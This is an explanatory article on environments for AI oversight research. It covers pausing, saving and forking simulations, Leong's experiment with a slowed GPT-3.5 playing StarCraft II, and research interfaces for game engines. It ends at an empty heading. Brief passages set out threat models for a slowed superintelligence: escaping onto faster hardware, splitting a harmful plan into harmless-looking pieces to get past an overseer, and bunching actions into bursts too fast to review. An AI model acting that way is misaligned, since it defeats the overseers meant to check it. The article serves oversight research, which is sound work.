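# Choosing environments for studying AI oversight: pausing, resuming, time and tooling

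## What an oversight experiment needs from its environment

AI oversight is the supervision of an AI agent by a person, or by a weaker AI system, with the power to approve, block, correct or stop what the agent does. To study it, researchers place an agent in an environment (a game, a simulator or a computer system), add an overseer, and record whether the overseer catches errors and sabotage and how much the supervision reduces the agent's speed and output. The way the environment handles time determines much of what researchers can learn from the experiment.

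If an agent acts five times a second and an overseer needs ten seconds to judge one action, the agent will act about fifty more times before the overseer decides. The experimenter can pause the environment after every action until the overseer has decided. The experiment then measures whether the overseer can tell a good action from a bad one, given enough time. Reviewing one minute of the agent's activity this way takes fifty minutes, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same overseer would be useful in an environment that doesn't pause.

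The experimenter can also let the world keep running while the overseer decides. By the time the verdict arrives, the agent has long since changed the situation, so the experiment measures how much damage accumulates before a correction and whether the correction still helps. The remaining option is to slow the agent to one action every ten seconds while the world keeps its normal pace. The overseer can then keep up, and the experiment measures how much worse the agent does its job with a fiftieth of the actions. A dispute over a language model slowed this way in the strategy game StarCraft II is about how to interpret that drop in performance.

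### Environment, state and time

The environment is everything the agent acts on and observes, including its rules and its clock. In Minecraft, that means the blocks, the creatures and the cycle of day and night. The engine is the program that computes the environment, which here is Minecraft's own code. *Unity* (Juliani, Berges and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction but calls the program a "simulator". An engine's limits apply to every environment built on it. For example, Project Malmo, a research platform based on Minecraft, lets researchers design their own scenarios, but as Juliani and colleagues point out, only ones that Minecraft's logic allows. Pausing usually depends on the engine too, so a new map or task will not make it possible.

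The state of an environment is the information that, together with the next action, determines what can happen next and how likely it is. For example, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a platform on which AI agents play Atari 2600 games. The state there is in effect the console's 1,024 bits of memory. The agent usually sees only the screen, and a single image of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving.

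Pong played from single pictures is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A plain Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a reward, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. A POMDP adds observations, so that, in the notation of *A Method for Speeding Up Value Iteration* (2013), the agent receives an observation z with probability P(z | s′, a) and never sees s′ itself. An overseer also receives observations of the same state, which may differ from the agent's.

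A synchronous environment, such as chess without a clock, changes only when the agent acts. A real-time environment, such as a road with traffic, keeps changing while the agent or the overseer thinks. Slowing the agent in the chess game only makes the experiment take longer, but slowing it on the road may make it fail completely. Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical framework, assume that the environment is synchronous. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) calls this the "Implicit Pause-able Environment Assumption" of MDPs.

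Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what changes without the assumption. In the turn-based scheme the agent sees state sₜ, picks action aₜ, and only then does the world move. In their real-time scheme the world moves under the action picked one step earlier, while the agent is still picking the next one:

κ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

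Here p gives the environment's transition probabilities, π is the agent's policy, and κ is the probability of the next pair of state and action. The state must now include the action already chosen, because sₜ alone no longer determines the probabilities of what follows. They proved that, with this addition, a synchronous environment can reproduce the real-time one exactly.

They also trained Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm, on simulated control tasks in both versions, and it did worse in real time. The experiment involved no overseer, but it suggests that scores from a simulator that pauses while the agent chooses an action can overstate how well the agent will perform in an environment that keeps running.

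The action ratio is the number of actions one party can take for each action of the other. In the opening scene it is 50:1. An Atari game shows sixty frames a second, and agents commonly hold each choice for four frames, so they make fifteen choices a second, a ratio of 150:1 against the same overseer. In a synchronous environment the experimenter can set the ratio directly. In a real-time one it also depends on the hardware, and Machado and colleagues list poor reproducibility across platforms and hardware as a drawback of environments with unpredictable communication delays. One remedy is a simulated clock that advances while the agent thinks, at a rate the experimenter sets.

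### Halting, continuing, restoring and forking

People use the word "pausing" for four abilities, and an environment may have some of them without the others.

To be pausable, an environment must be able to halt at any moment, and the halt must not alter what would have happened next. MuJoCo's *Simulation*, a manual page for a physics engine popular in robotics research, describes an environment that comes close, since simulated time advances only when the researcher's program calls for another step. Pausing is harder on a computer connected to outside services. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves and restores the environments of language-model agents but cannot freeze a remote server. The system waits for every running command and remote call to finish, blocks new ones, and only then takes its copy, so an overseer could not save the situation halfway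 through a long command.

To continue after a halt, all the parts must restart together, with nothing lost in between. Connections are a weak point. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox (a sealed-off computer system for an agent to work in) that keeps the agent's connection to its language model in a separate proxy. This lets a request already sent make progress while the sandbox copies the agent's processes.

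Resumability includes both continuing after a halt and restoring a saved run later, possibly on another machine. *Checkpoints and simulation state*, from the documentation of the physics simulator Genesis World, describes two kinds of saved state. The light snapshot holds positions, velocities and similar quantities, and restoring it resets simulated time to zero. The full checkpoint also holds the control inputs, the contacts between bodies and the solver's cached values, so a restored run continues bit for bit as the original did. Researchers can save the full checkpoint to a file and open it on a machine that has none of the original models or textures. If the new session uses a different numerical precision, the values are converted and the match may be only approximate.

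Forking means starting several runs from one saved state to compare them. It may be the most valuable of the four for oversight research. An experimenter can save the state just before an overseer blocks an action, run one branch with the block and one without it, and compare the two to measure the block's effect. MuJoCo supports exact forks, since copying the full set of inputs into a second instance makes both produce identical results. *DeltaBox* forks a whole sandbox into several branches and restores one in a few milliseconds, provided a frozen copy is still in memory.

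A software "fork" is not always an identical copy. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running language-model agents under tight permissions, a checkpoint keeps the model's pending actions, but a fork deliberately drops them, along with any expired permissions. This is sensible for security, but it makes the fork a poor way to compare overseers, because a dropped action may be the one the overseer was about to judge.

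### What a complete saved state holds

A saved state is complete if a run resumed from it is indistinguishable from one that was never interrupted. Small omissions matter because tiny differences grow exponentially in many physical systems. For example, MuJoCo's list of what to save includes the accelerations from the previous step, which the solver uses as its first guess at the next answer. Their effect on the physics is negligible, but in such systems a run restored without them soon follows a different path.

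With an agent and an overseer present, the saved state has to hold at least the following, besides the visible situation:

- The state of the random-number generator, so that the next draw comes out as it would have.
- Every timer. Restore a light Genesis World snapshot in an experiment that gives the overseer until second thirty to object, and the count begins again from zero.
- Actions already under way, such as a key press the engine has yet to process, a command still running, or a request waiting for approval.
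- The agent's own memory. An agent in a POMDP usually does better by remembering what it has observed, as *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) explains, so the same world with an emptied memory is a different experiment.
- Outside services. Guo and colleagues give the case of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Roll back only the local files and the report no longer agrees with the database.

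A restored Atari game can diverge from the original run if the saved state omits the emulator's random seed. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the current platform by default ignores the agent's choice with probability 0.25 at each frame and repeats the previous action. plangym, a Python package that saves and restores such games, includes the seed in the saved state only if the researcher turns on a setting.

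Suppose a researcher uses the recommended randomness and saves a game of Q*bert, in which the player hops about a pyramid, just as the agent changes direction near the edge. The researcher restores the game twice and sends the same new action both times. One run executes the new action, but the other repeats the old one, so the character jumps off the pyramid and the agent loses a life. At each frame where the chosen action differs from the last one executed, two runs with independent draws have a 37.5% chance (2 × 0.25 × 0.75) of executing different actions. After ten such frames, the chance that they still match is below 1%. If an overseer had been present only in the run where the agent survived, the researcher could easily have credited the overseer with saving the life.

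Outside services are the hardest item on the list. Guo and colleagues record an undo action for each change to the remote database, rather than copying the database, and on a rollback they apply these actions in reverse order. Their prototype does this for database commands and rejects requests it cannot undo. It also relies on no other user altering the same data. Forking is more restricted, because the forked agent loses access to the service unless the service can keep separate branches of its own.

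After a rollback, they let the agent remember what went wrong, which helps it finish the task. In a Mario game, an agent allowed to retry from saved points scored fifteen times as much as one that was not. These tests had no overseer. In a comparison of overseers, that memory would make the comparison unfair, because the agent in the second branch would benefit from what it learned in the first.

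Even with a perfect copy of the environment, results can vary because of the model and the human overseer. Language models do not reliably give the same answer twice, so researchers need to do many runs from each saved state and compare averages. Researchers also cannot reset a human overseer's memory, and a person who has watched one branch knows what is coming in the next. They therefore need different overseers for each branch, or at least need to vary the order in which overseers see the branches.

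### What an overseer adds

An ordinary agent benchmark resets the environment, lets the agent play to the end and records a score. For this, researchers want a simulator that runs far faster than real time, supports many parallel runs and lets them control the configuration even during a run, as Juliani and colleagues recommend. The Atari emulator runs at thousands of frames a second. A typical training run takes 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play at normal speed, according to Machado and colleagues.

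A human overseer cannot work at that speed. At four frames per choice, those 200 million frames contain 50 million choices, and an overseer who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly sixteen years. Speed still helps in reaching the moments worth judging, but the experimenter then has to save those moments and present them to the overseer at a human pace. An experiment whose two parties work at such different speeds therefore depends on saving and restoring far more than a benchmark does.

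To allow interventions in mid-run, the environment must also accept a command from someone other than the agent, at a moment the agent did not choose, and it needs a rule for the action already under way. Machado and colleagues describe how much such a rule can affect the outcome, again in Q*bert without an overseer. If the game repeats old actions at random, an agent that sees the edge coming can switch to doing nothing and will probably be safe. If the game instead delays new actions by a random time, the old action continues until the delay has passed, even if the agent has already switched, so a fall is more likely. An overseer's block would carry the same risk, and a researcher who did not know the rule might blame the overseer's judgement.

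An oversight experiment needs logs that record when the agent proposed an action, when the overseer saw it, when the overseer gave a verdict and when the verdict took effect, in both simulated and wall-clock time. Without these times, the experimenter cannot tell from a final score whether an overseer missed a bad action or saw it and answered too late. Genesis World's recordings include both kinds of time for each step, but they cover only the simulation. The log must also survive a rollback, or the record of the overseer's decisions on the discarded branch will be lost. *Agent libOS* preserves its human, model and audit records when it restores a checkpoint.

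Funders have begun to ask for environments designed with oversight in mind. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for proposals on systems of many agents, wants them scalable, faithful to the behaviour of the most capable agents, safe, reproducible, and clear about which real conditions their results apply to. It also invites work on logging across many agents. Control of the clock is absent from the call, as are pausing and forking, and for a study of human overseers these come first. A fuller set of criteria would be:

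- The environment halts at any moment without changing what follows.
- A saved run continues exactly, later and on another machine.
- Several runs can start from one saved state, with the agent's memory included.
- The experimenter sets the action ratio, and a faster computer does not change it.
- The overseer can step in during a run, under a known rule for actions already under way.
- The logs cover agent and overseer on a common clock and survive a rollback.
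- Runs are cheap enough, and parallel enough, to repeat many times.
- The agent has learned to act at the pace under test, so that its score reflects the pace and not its unfamiliarity.
- The task resembles real use closely enough for the result to carry over.
- A human overseer can follow what is going on. An agent can play Atari from the 1,024 bits of console memory, but a person needs the picture, at a speed the eye can follow, and enough knowledge of the game to recognise a bad move.

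## A slowed language model in StarCraft II

In 2024 Lester Leong published an experiment in which a language model played the strategy game StarCraft II with an artificial delay on its replies. It was an early test of a proposal for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their overseers. Developers would run such a system slowly enough that the overseer has time to check what it does.

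Leong had set out the idea a few months earlier in *Slowed ASI* (artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability). Leong treats total intelligence as the product of the quality of the thinking, its speed, and the number of agents working together. A developer could then raise the quality and keep the total down by cutting the speed. Leong imagines a plant that takes 30 to 40 years to produce a theory as good as Einstein's relativity. The theory would be just as good, and people would have decades to watch it develop.

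The proposal borrows from iterated amplification, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's plan for using many aligned agents to align a smarter one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, doubts that developers could easily preserve alignment across many agents. Leong hoped to avoid this objection by varying the speed of agents instead of their number.

Leong thinks slow hardware alone would not contain a superintelligence, because with unlimited time the system would find a way onto faster machines. Instead, Leong conjectures that slowing the system could let weaker overseers supervise it effectively. For this to work, the slowed system has to think as well as it did at full speed, and extra time has to make up for the overseer's lower ability. Leong concedes that extra time may not be enough. Many people doubt that a chimpanzee would discover relativity even in a million years, and the gap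 between a human and a superintelligence might be just as hard to close.

*Slowed ASI* described physically slow computers, built from DNA or chemical reactions. A reader pointed out that it would be easier to slow a model on an ordinary computer. Leong agreed and sketched a test in which a weaker model running fast tries to supervise a stronger model running slowly, on a task where the weaker one would struggle at equal speeds. The StarCraft experiment includes the slow model but has an opponent trying to destroy the model's base instead of a supervisor.

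Leong chose a real-time strategy game because the clock keeps running for both players, the goals are clear, and winning takes both long-term plans and small-scale decisions. The player also faces an opponent, and Leong expects an unaligned superintelligence to be adversarial too. StarCraft II was already a familiar test for AI. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, which is about DeepMind's StarCraft program, researchers had picked the game mostly because it is popular and hard for AI.

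Leong decided against agents trained by reinforcement learning, like DeepMind's program. They choose each action in one quick step, with most of their skill fixed during training, so there is little thinking to slow down. Developers could not intervene in the reasoning of OpenAI's o1-preview, the only major reasoning model at the time, so Leong used an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a prompt that made it reason step by step.

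### How a language model plays

In StarCraft II, each player gathers minerals and gas, puts up buildings, trains an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) presented TextStarCraft II, an environment that lets language models play the game. A program describes the game to the model in words, covering resources, units, buildings, work in progress, research and whatever the player can see of the enemy. The model answers with broad orders, such as training a worker, building a Gateway (which produces soldiers), sending a scout or attacking. Ready-made scripts handle the details, including where a building goes and which enemy a soldier shoots at.

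Asking the model for a decision at every step would be slow and expensive, so Ma and colleagues collect several observations before each request. A rule-based program shortens each observation, and the environment combines them into one summary. The model then follows a fixed outline covering its own position, the enemy's likely strategy and some suggestions, and ends with a numbered list of decisions. A text-matching program turns the decisions into orders and puts them in a queue, and the game takes them one at a time. In one of Leong's logs, the request contains five observations from 0:31 to 0:32 on the game clock. The reply contains ten decisions, beginning with a worker and a Pylon, a building that powers other buildings and raises the limit on units.

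The game has a built-in opponent with ten levels. GPT-3.5 won every game at levels 1 to 3, 84% of games at level 4 and 50% at level 5. In a separate test, it won 11 of 20 games at level 5. When the prompt gave it a simpler outline to follow, the same model won only 12.5% of its games at level 4 and none at level 5.

### Results at six speeds

In those games, according to Leong, StarCraft II paused until the model replied. When Leong switched to real-time play, the win rate at level 5 fell from about half to zero. At this point the only delay was the six seconds or so that the model needed for each reply.

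This drop in win rate is good evidence that slowdowns degrade performance. Leong calls it proof, but part of the drop could have another cause, because the two win rates come from different people running the game at different times, and Leong does not report how many real-time games there were.

Another result from Ma and colleagues supports Leong's interpretation. They trained a small model on records of GPT-3.5's games. It won 8 of 20 games against level 5, slightly fewer than GPT-3.5, but it needed only 64 milliseconds per step. In real time, it won 5 of 10 games against a human player in the Gold league. A fast imitator of GPT-3.5 could therefore compete in real time, though nobody ran it and GPT-3.5 under the same conditions.

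For the main experiment, Leong lowered the opponent to level 1, "Very Easy", and added a delay to each request. The average reply took 6.153 seconds, so a 100% slowdown means 6.153 extra seconds. In real-time play the game updates 22.4 times a second, which allows a conversion from seconds to game updates:

| Slowdown | Seconds per reply | Game updates per reply | Wins out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
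| 0% | 6.2 | 138 | 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 | 276 | 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 | 413 | 9 |
| 300% | 24.6 | 551 | 7 |
| 400% | 30.8 | 689 | 2 |
| 500% | 36.9 | 827 | 0 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the overall decline from ten wins in ten to none. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small sets of wins and losses, gives p of about 0.00001. The sharp drop from seven wins in ten at 300% to two in ten at 400% is less certain. Its p-value is about 0.07, so a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if both settings were equally hard. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate is 35% to 93% for seven wins in ten and 3% to 56% for two in ten.

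This matters because Leong wanted to know how performance changes as the slowdown grows. With ten games per setting, a sudden collapse at some threshold is hard to distinguish from a steady decline. Twenty games per setting in the same proportions would have given p of about 0.004 for that drop. The two perfect scores are also hard to interpret, since an agent that beats an easy opponent every time can get much worse before it loses a game.

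The delay made the model act on older information and also give fewer orders. If each reply holds ten orders and the model waits for one reply before starting the next, it can give at most 98 orders a minute with no slowdown and 16 with a 500% slowdown. An experimenter could separate the two effects by letting the slowest agent queue sixty orders per reply. The delay slowed only the strategy, because it did not apply to the scripts that aim and place units.

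Leong attributes the defeats to slow reactions and says the model's thinking stayed good throughout. A log from a losing battle only partly supports this. Nearly fourteen minutes into the game, the model had 12,120 unspent minerals, enough for eighty Gateways, but it had only one Gateway and an army of 32 workers. It described this as the early game. Its next ten decisions included four more workers and a weapons upgrade that requires a Forge, which it did not have. The delay may explain the unspent minerals, since an agent that gives few orders cannot spend quickly, but it does not explain the choice of orders as easily.

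A reader found a mistake in TextStarCraft II. In one log the environment rejected an order to build an Assimilator, which collects gas, because the player had no Pylon, but StarCraft II has no such requirement. Leong agreed, contacted the environment's developers and planned to correct the code, but expected little change in the win rates. The reader expected the same, because the error affected every speed alike. They are probably right, although a wrongly rejected order delays a slow agent more. The model can try again after about six seconds with no slowdown, but only after 37 seconds at 500%. The reader could spot the mistake only because the environment records each failed order with a reason.

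### Why the waiting mode did not help

TextStarCraft II already had a mode that pauses the game until the model responds, and an overseer would want to be able to pause. But Leong slowed the model in wall-clock time, and in that mode the delay would have made the games take longer without changing how they played out. The experiment therefore had to run in real time, where stopping to examine an order would have changed the game.

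The results also depend on the equipment, as in any real-time environment. Leong's figure of 6.153 seconds is an average for one model, over one connection, at one time. Ma and colleagues report a delay of 1.2 seconds per step for GPT-3.5, which matches Leong's figure only if one reply covers about five steps.

A simulated clock would avoid both problems. The experimenter would stop the game until the reply arrives, then advance it by a fixed number of updates before the new orders enter the queue. That number would be 138 for the baseline and 827 for the slowest setting. StarCraft II's programming interface can advance the game by a counted number of updates, so this would not require changing the game. A human overseer could spend ten minutes on a list of orders, and the game would then advance by only ten seconds.

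TextStarCraft II would suit such a study in one respect, because the model writes out its analysis and a list of orders before the game carries the orders out. An overseer could read both at that point and veto any of the orders. In real time at 500%, the overseer would have about 37 seconds to check each list before the next one arrived.

### Seconds or action ratios

A commenter gave the most detailed criticism of the experiment, suggesting that Leong measure action ratios instead of seconds or percentages. An experimenter could then test any ratio, such as 3:2, and plot playing strength against it. The commenter suggested measuring strength in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. On this scale, Leong's nine, seven and two wins correspond to a lead of about 380 points, a lead of about 150 and a deficit of about 240. The settings with ten wins or none give no finite rating,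 so half of the games would add little to the curve.

The commenter also expected that some events happen too quickly for a slow agent to influence, however skilled it is. A curve measured over many ratios might show how much of the loss comes from such events.

Leong had considered action ratios and gave two reasons for not using them. There is no detailed log of the built-in opponent's actions, so one side of the ratio is unknown. Two language-model agents could play each other and log everything, but TextStarCraft II did not allow this in real time, probably because both copies of the game have to run on one computer. Leong thought a powerful enough machine could manage 40 to 50 frames a second. Actions also differ in length, so two agents with different strategies may do different amounts of work at the same ratio. A fair comparison would need to weight the actions or use many more games.

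The missing log would matter less in a study of oversight, which needs the ratio of the agent's speed to its overseer's. The experimenter can log both, whatever the opponent does. Differences between actions would still be a problem, because an overseer can approve a new worker much faster than a plan of attack.

The commenter answered that StarCraft II might be a bad choice, because researchers should not have to worry about finding a computer fast enough for their experiment. The commenter recommended a partially observable environment that can be "paused & resumed appropriately" and has "sane tooling", or, better still, one with continuous actions and time. In continuous time, actions need not fall on fixed steps, so an experimenter can set a ratio of 1.3:1 as easily as 2:1.

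Leong replied that simpler strategy games exist. One, microRTS, needs little computing power and can run many games in parallel, but it had no tools for language models. StarCraft II also allows a wide range of strategies, and it is popular enough for human evaluators to understand and supervise what an agent is doing. This is a good reason to use it with human overseers, but Leong's experiment had none, so it had the drawbacks of a commercial game without that advantage. The tools for language models have improved since then. *LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduced another StarCraft II environment for them, with built-in support for several agents working together.

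### Do slowed agents only look weaker?

The same commenter objected that slowing down any existing model puts it off-policy, meaning that it acts in conditions unlike those it learned in. It may then play worse than a slow player has to. A fast StarCraft player can direct individual soldiers in a fight, while a slow one does better to build up its economy and rely on defences that fire without orders. An agent that has only played at one speed has had no reason to learn the other style. The commenter compared this to the chess program Stockfish playing without its queen, which it does very badly, partly because nobody trained it on such positions.

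The argument is easier to assess with some notation. Let V(π, r) be the win rate of agent π at action ratio r, and let V\*(r) be the best win rate any agent could reach at that ratio. The agent's shortfall is g(r) = V\*(r) − V(π, r), which is never negative. If an experimenter slows the agent from ratio r₀ to ratio r₁, the measured drop is

V(π, r₀) − V(π, r₁) = [V\*(r₀) − V\*(r₁)] + [g(r₁) − g(r₀)]

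The difference V\*(r₀) − V\*(r₁) is the loss that no agent could avoid. The difference g(r₁) − g(r₀) is the extra loss from being unprepared for the slower pace, which an agent could remove by learning to play slowly. This distinction matters for the commenter's concern about safety, because anyone who takes the whole drop as unavoidable will believe that slowed agents are less capable, and therefore safer, than they are.

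The size of the extra loss in Leong's games is unknown, because GPT-3.5 was not an expert even at normal speed, but there are signs that it was substantial. The standard prompt does not include how long a reply takes, and Leong describes no change to it, so the model had little reason to plan for long gaps between orders. In the losing battle, its suggestions included Photon Cannons and Shield Batteries, which help defend a base without further orders, but neither was among its ten decisions. In a game from Ma and colleagues, a language-model agent predicted an early attack and ordered both.

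A better prompt had also raised GPT-3.5's win rate at level 5 from zero to 50%. A prompt written for slow play might therefore recover some of the games lost at 400%. This would be easy to test by telling the model that its orders must last thirty seconds and playing the same opponent again.

The commenter's more thorough remedy was to train an agent from scratch at many ratios in a much simpler game. Leong answered that the objection might hold for models whose ability comes mainly from training, but not for future reasoning models, which could notice that they were too slow to react and switch to long-term strategy without new training. Simulations that count an agent's thinking time against it have since provided some evidence on this point.

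If Leong is right about reasoning models, the GPT-3.5 results are a poor guide to them. A model that adapts to its own slowness will lose less from a given delay, so the StarCraft win rates would understate what it can do. But Leong also expected reasoning models to be especially vulnerable to a slowdown, because so much of their ability depends on thinking at the time of use. An experiment with a single older model cannot show which of these opposing effects is larger.

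The objection counts more against the idea that slow agents are harmless than against Leong's original conjecture, which requires the overseer to have enough time but doesn't require the agent to be weak. In a later proposal, Leong has a fast but weaker AI approve or veto everything a slowed superintelligence produces before it reaches the outside world. The overseer could inspect the output one bit at a time. Looking 60 bits ahead would mean checking 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible continuations. Leong accepts that the superintelligence might split a harmful plan into pieces that each look harmless, but expects the overseer to recognise the plan as the pieces accumulate. Testing this would require an overseer that reads the agent's orders and tries to stop the harmful ones.

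## Fitting research tools to commercial game engines

An overseer who reads an agent's orders and stops the harmful ones needs access to the game that ordinary players do not have. A commercial game is designed for a person using a screen, mouse and keyboard, and it often does not wait for the player to act. Before researchers can use it, someone has to add ways for programs to read the game's state and send orders, make the game wait, run it without a screen, and record what happened. Some researchers have added these features to a closed game without the developer's help. Others had the developer's help, chose an old game with open code, or wrote a small game of their own. They built these environments for agents that learn or compete, and none of the experiments below had an overseer.

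### Code injected into Brood War

StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II, came out in 1998 without an interface for research programs. Outside programmers later wrote one, called BWAPI. *TorchCraft* (Synnaeve, Nardelli and colleagues, 2016) used it to connect the game to Torch, a machine-learning library. The method inserts code into the engine while it runs. On each pass through its main loop, the engine takes the players' orders and computes the effects. The inserted code then sends the new state to the learning program and waits for a reply before the next pass, which turns the real-time game into a synchronous environment.

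TorchCraft runs in two modes. In game-controlled mode, the engine treats the inserted code as a player. The connection closes at the end of each match, so the learning program has to reconnect, but researchers can easily run several games at once. In game-attached mode, the connection lasts from match to match, but each simultaneous game needs its own virtual machine.

The inserted code also sends each unit's position, hit points, current target and the number of frames before each weapon can fire again. TorchCraft can store these records, and a researcher could use them to find the moment when an agent went wrong. They cannot be used to restart the game at that moment, because TorchCraft's main functions connect to the engine, receive its state and send orders, but none of them loads a stored state.

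### The official StarCraft II interface

Blizzard, the developer of StarCraft II, worked with DeepMind to open the game's engine to researchers. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) presented a programming interface, a Python environment called PySC2, and a headless Linux build, which runs without a screen.

StarCraft II advances in updates, 16 a second at normal speed and 22.4 at the faster speed. Real-time mode uses the faster speed. In stepped mode, the game computes the next update only after every player has requested it, with no time limit. An experimenter could therefore place an overseer between the agent and the game and hold back the request until the overseer has approved the agent's order, but would have to write the code for this. Blizzard's *StarCraft II Client* lists the interface's purposes as scripted bots, learning bots, replay analysis and software that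 assists a human player.

The interface reports when an order fails. Some orders fail immediately, for example when the player lacks the resources for a building. Others fail later, for example when an enemy unit has occupied the building site by the time the worker arrives. In an oversight experiment, these reports would help distinguish orders the overseer blocked from orders the game refused.

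PySC2 makes an agent play much as a person does. The agent moves a camera, selects units and gives them orders, choosing from about 300 types of action. Vinyals and colleagues let their agents act once every eight game updates, which they put at about 180 actions a minute, a reasonable pace for an intermediate player. A human overseer has a better chance of following this than of following a program that orders hundreds of units individually.

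The agent's view differs slightly from a person's, though. A player looks at the battlefield at an angle, while PySC2 gives the agent simplified maps drawn from directly above, so the agent sees a little more at the front and a little less at the back. An overseer watching the ordinary picture could blame the agent for ignoring an enemy that was outside its view. PySC2 includes a viewer that shows the agent's maps beside a picture that people can read, and an overseer should probably have both.

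### Saving and reloading in mid-match

A program can save a StarCraft II match in progress and reload it. BurnySc2's *class sc2.client.Client(ws, save_replay_path=None)*, a manual page for a Python library for writing StarCraft II bots, describes the save as a bookmark in the game's memory, so it disappears when the game closes and a second machine cannot open it. RubyDoc.info's *Api::RequestQuickSave* shows that the save request takes no arguments, so a researcher cannot name a save and probably cannot keep more than one.

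Loading crashes the game if nobody has saved first. A successful load resets the game's update count and match clock to zero, but the bot's own step count continues. Suppose a researcher saves at eight minutes, just before an overseer blocks an attack. After the reload the clock shows 0:00, so a bot told to expand at nine minutes will do so eight minutes late. Different events in the overseer's log will also have the same timestamp. To correct this, the researcher has to add 10,752 updates, or eight minutes' worth, to every later reading of the update count.

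The bookmark saves only the game, so the researcher has to save and restore a language model's memory of the match separately. The researcher would also be wise to load the same bookmark twice, send the same orders and compare the results, in case the random-number generator does not return to its earlier state.

Researchers can also fork a match by rerunning it from the start, though this is slower than using the bookmark. StarCraft II is deterministic if the random seed and game version stay the same, so a program can start a new match with the old seed, send every recorded order at its original update, and stop at the point of interest. Reaching the ten-minute mark takes 13,440 updates, which stepped mode can run as fast as the computer allows. Several machines can rerun the match at once, so researchers can run many branches in parallel, which the bookmark doesn't permit.

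Games written for research make this much easier. In OpenSpiel, a collection of such games, one call copies the current state, and moves in the copy don't affect the original. *Custom opening*, from the manual for the research game GoBigger, explains how to save a match to a file and start again from the middle. One reason it gives for doing this is to return to the point where an agent made a mistake and let it try something else.

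### Letting the agent choose when to look again

Stepped mode does not fix how many updates pass between one decision and the next. Vinyals and colleagues set the number at eight. In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), agents built on DeepMind's AlphaStar program choose the number themselves. Each action has seven arguments, including what to do, which units should do it, where, and the delay, which is the number of updates the game runs before the agent observes it again. An update lasts 45 milliseconds, so an agent that sets a delay of 22 sees nothing for about a second of play, whatever the enemy does. The game runs exactly 22 updates even if the agent's neural network needs a minute to compute its next action, so a slow computer does not put the agent at a disadvantage.

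Mathieu and colleagues trained the agents on records of human games. An average game lasts 11 minutes, or about 15,000 updates, and players do nothing in most of those updates. The researchers kept only the updates in which the player acted and stored the gaps between them as delays. This cut the records to about 1,250 observations per game, a twelfth of their original length.

With steps of unequal length, the formula for the value of a position has to count updates instead of decisions:

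v(sₜ) = E[γᴰ · r], where D = d(aₜ) + d(aₜ₊₁) + … up to the end of the game

Here r is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a defeat, d(a) is the delay in action a, and E is the average over possible games. D is the number of updates left to play, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes distant wins count for less. If D counted decisions, an agent could make a win look more valuable by observing less often. For example, with γ at 0.999, a win 1,250 decisions away would be worth 0.29, but the same win reached in 125 decisions with longer delays would be worth 0.88.

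The delay gives oversight studies a simple way to set the action ratio. An experimenter could forbid delays shorter than 224 updates, which would limit the agent to one decision every ten seconds of game time on any computer. Without such a limit, an agent that picks its own timing could save its actions for a burst that the overseer has no time to read. The objection to Leong's experiment would apply here too, because these agents learned from people who acted about every half second and would be off-policy at one decision every ten seconds.

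### Choosing an engine that can wait

For *ViZDoom*, Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) wanted a three-dimensional world that an agent sees in first person, and thought it wasteful to write one from scratch. They drew up nine requirements for an existing shooting game. It had to be popular and open-source, light enough to run several copies on one machine, and fast enough not to hold up learning. They also wanted adjustable picture sizes, multiplayer games, easy tools for making scenarios, and support for several programming languages and operating systems. Finally, they wanted total control over the game's processing, so that the game could wait for the agent to decide.

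Doom, from 1993, met most of these. Six other games lost:

| Game | Disk space | Main reasons for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreal Tournament 2004 | 6 GB | No control over the speed of the game, no direct access to the picture |
| Half-Life 2 | 4.5 GB | Similar limits, and a client-server design that makes synchronising difficult |
| Quake III Arena | 70 MB | Client-server design, no scripting |
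| Doom 3 | 2 GB | Complex code, Windows-only tools, scattered community |
| Unreal Tournament (then unreleased) | Over 10 GB | High system requirements |
| Cube | 35 MB | No update since 2005, too little known |

Three of the six games were hard to control or synchronise, which counted against them. Doom takes up 40 MB, its code is easy to understand, and it can render without a graphics card, so it runs on a server with no screen.

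In ViZDoom's asynchronous modes, the game runs at 35 frames a second and a slow agent misses frames. In the synchronous modes, the game waits for the agent, behaves deterministically, and can run at nearly 7,000 frames a second on a single processor core, about 200 times normal speed. Both kinds have a player version and a spectator version. In the spectator version, a person plays and the agent learns by watching, whereas a human overseer needs to watch the agent play. Games with several players are asynchronous, so if a researcher adds a human as a second player, the game no longer waits for the agent.

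Kempka and colleagues ran one experiment that is relevant to the dispute over slowed agents. An agent stood in a room with a motionless monster and had to line up a shot. They trained a separate agent at each of fifteen decision rates, from one decision per frame to one every 41 frames, or about 1.2 seconds. Between decisions, the agent repeated its last choice. Learning was slowest with a decision at every frame, and it generally became faster and smoother as the gaps grew. Leong's critic proposed a similar remedy, which was to train agents at the pace under test. But reacting slowly matters little when the monster stands still, so the experiment cannot show how much a slow pace hurts performance when the surroundings change quickly.

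### Writing a new strategy game

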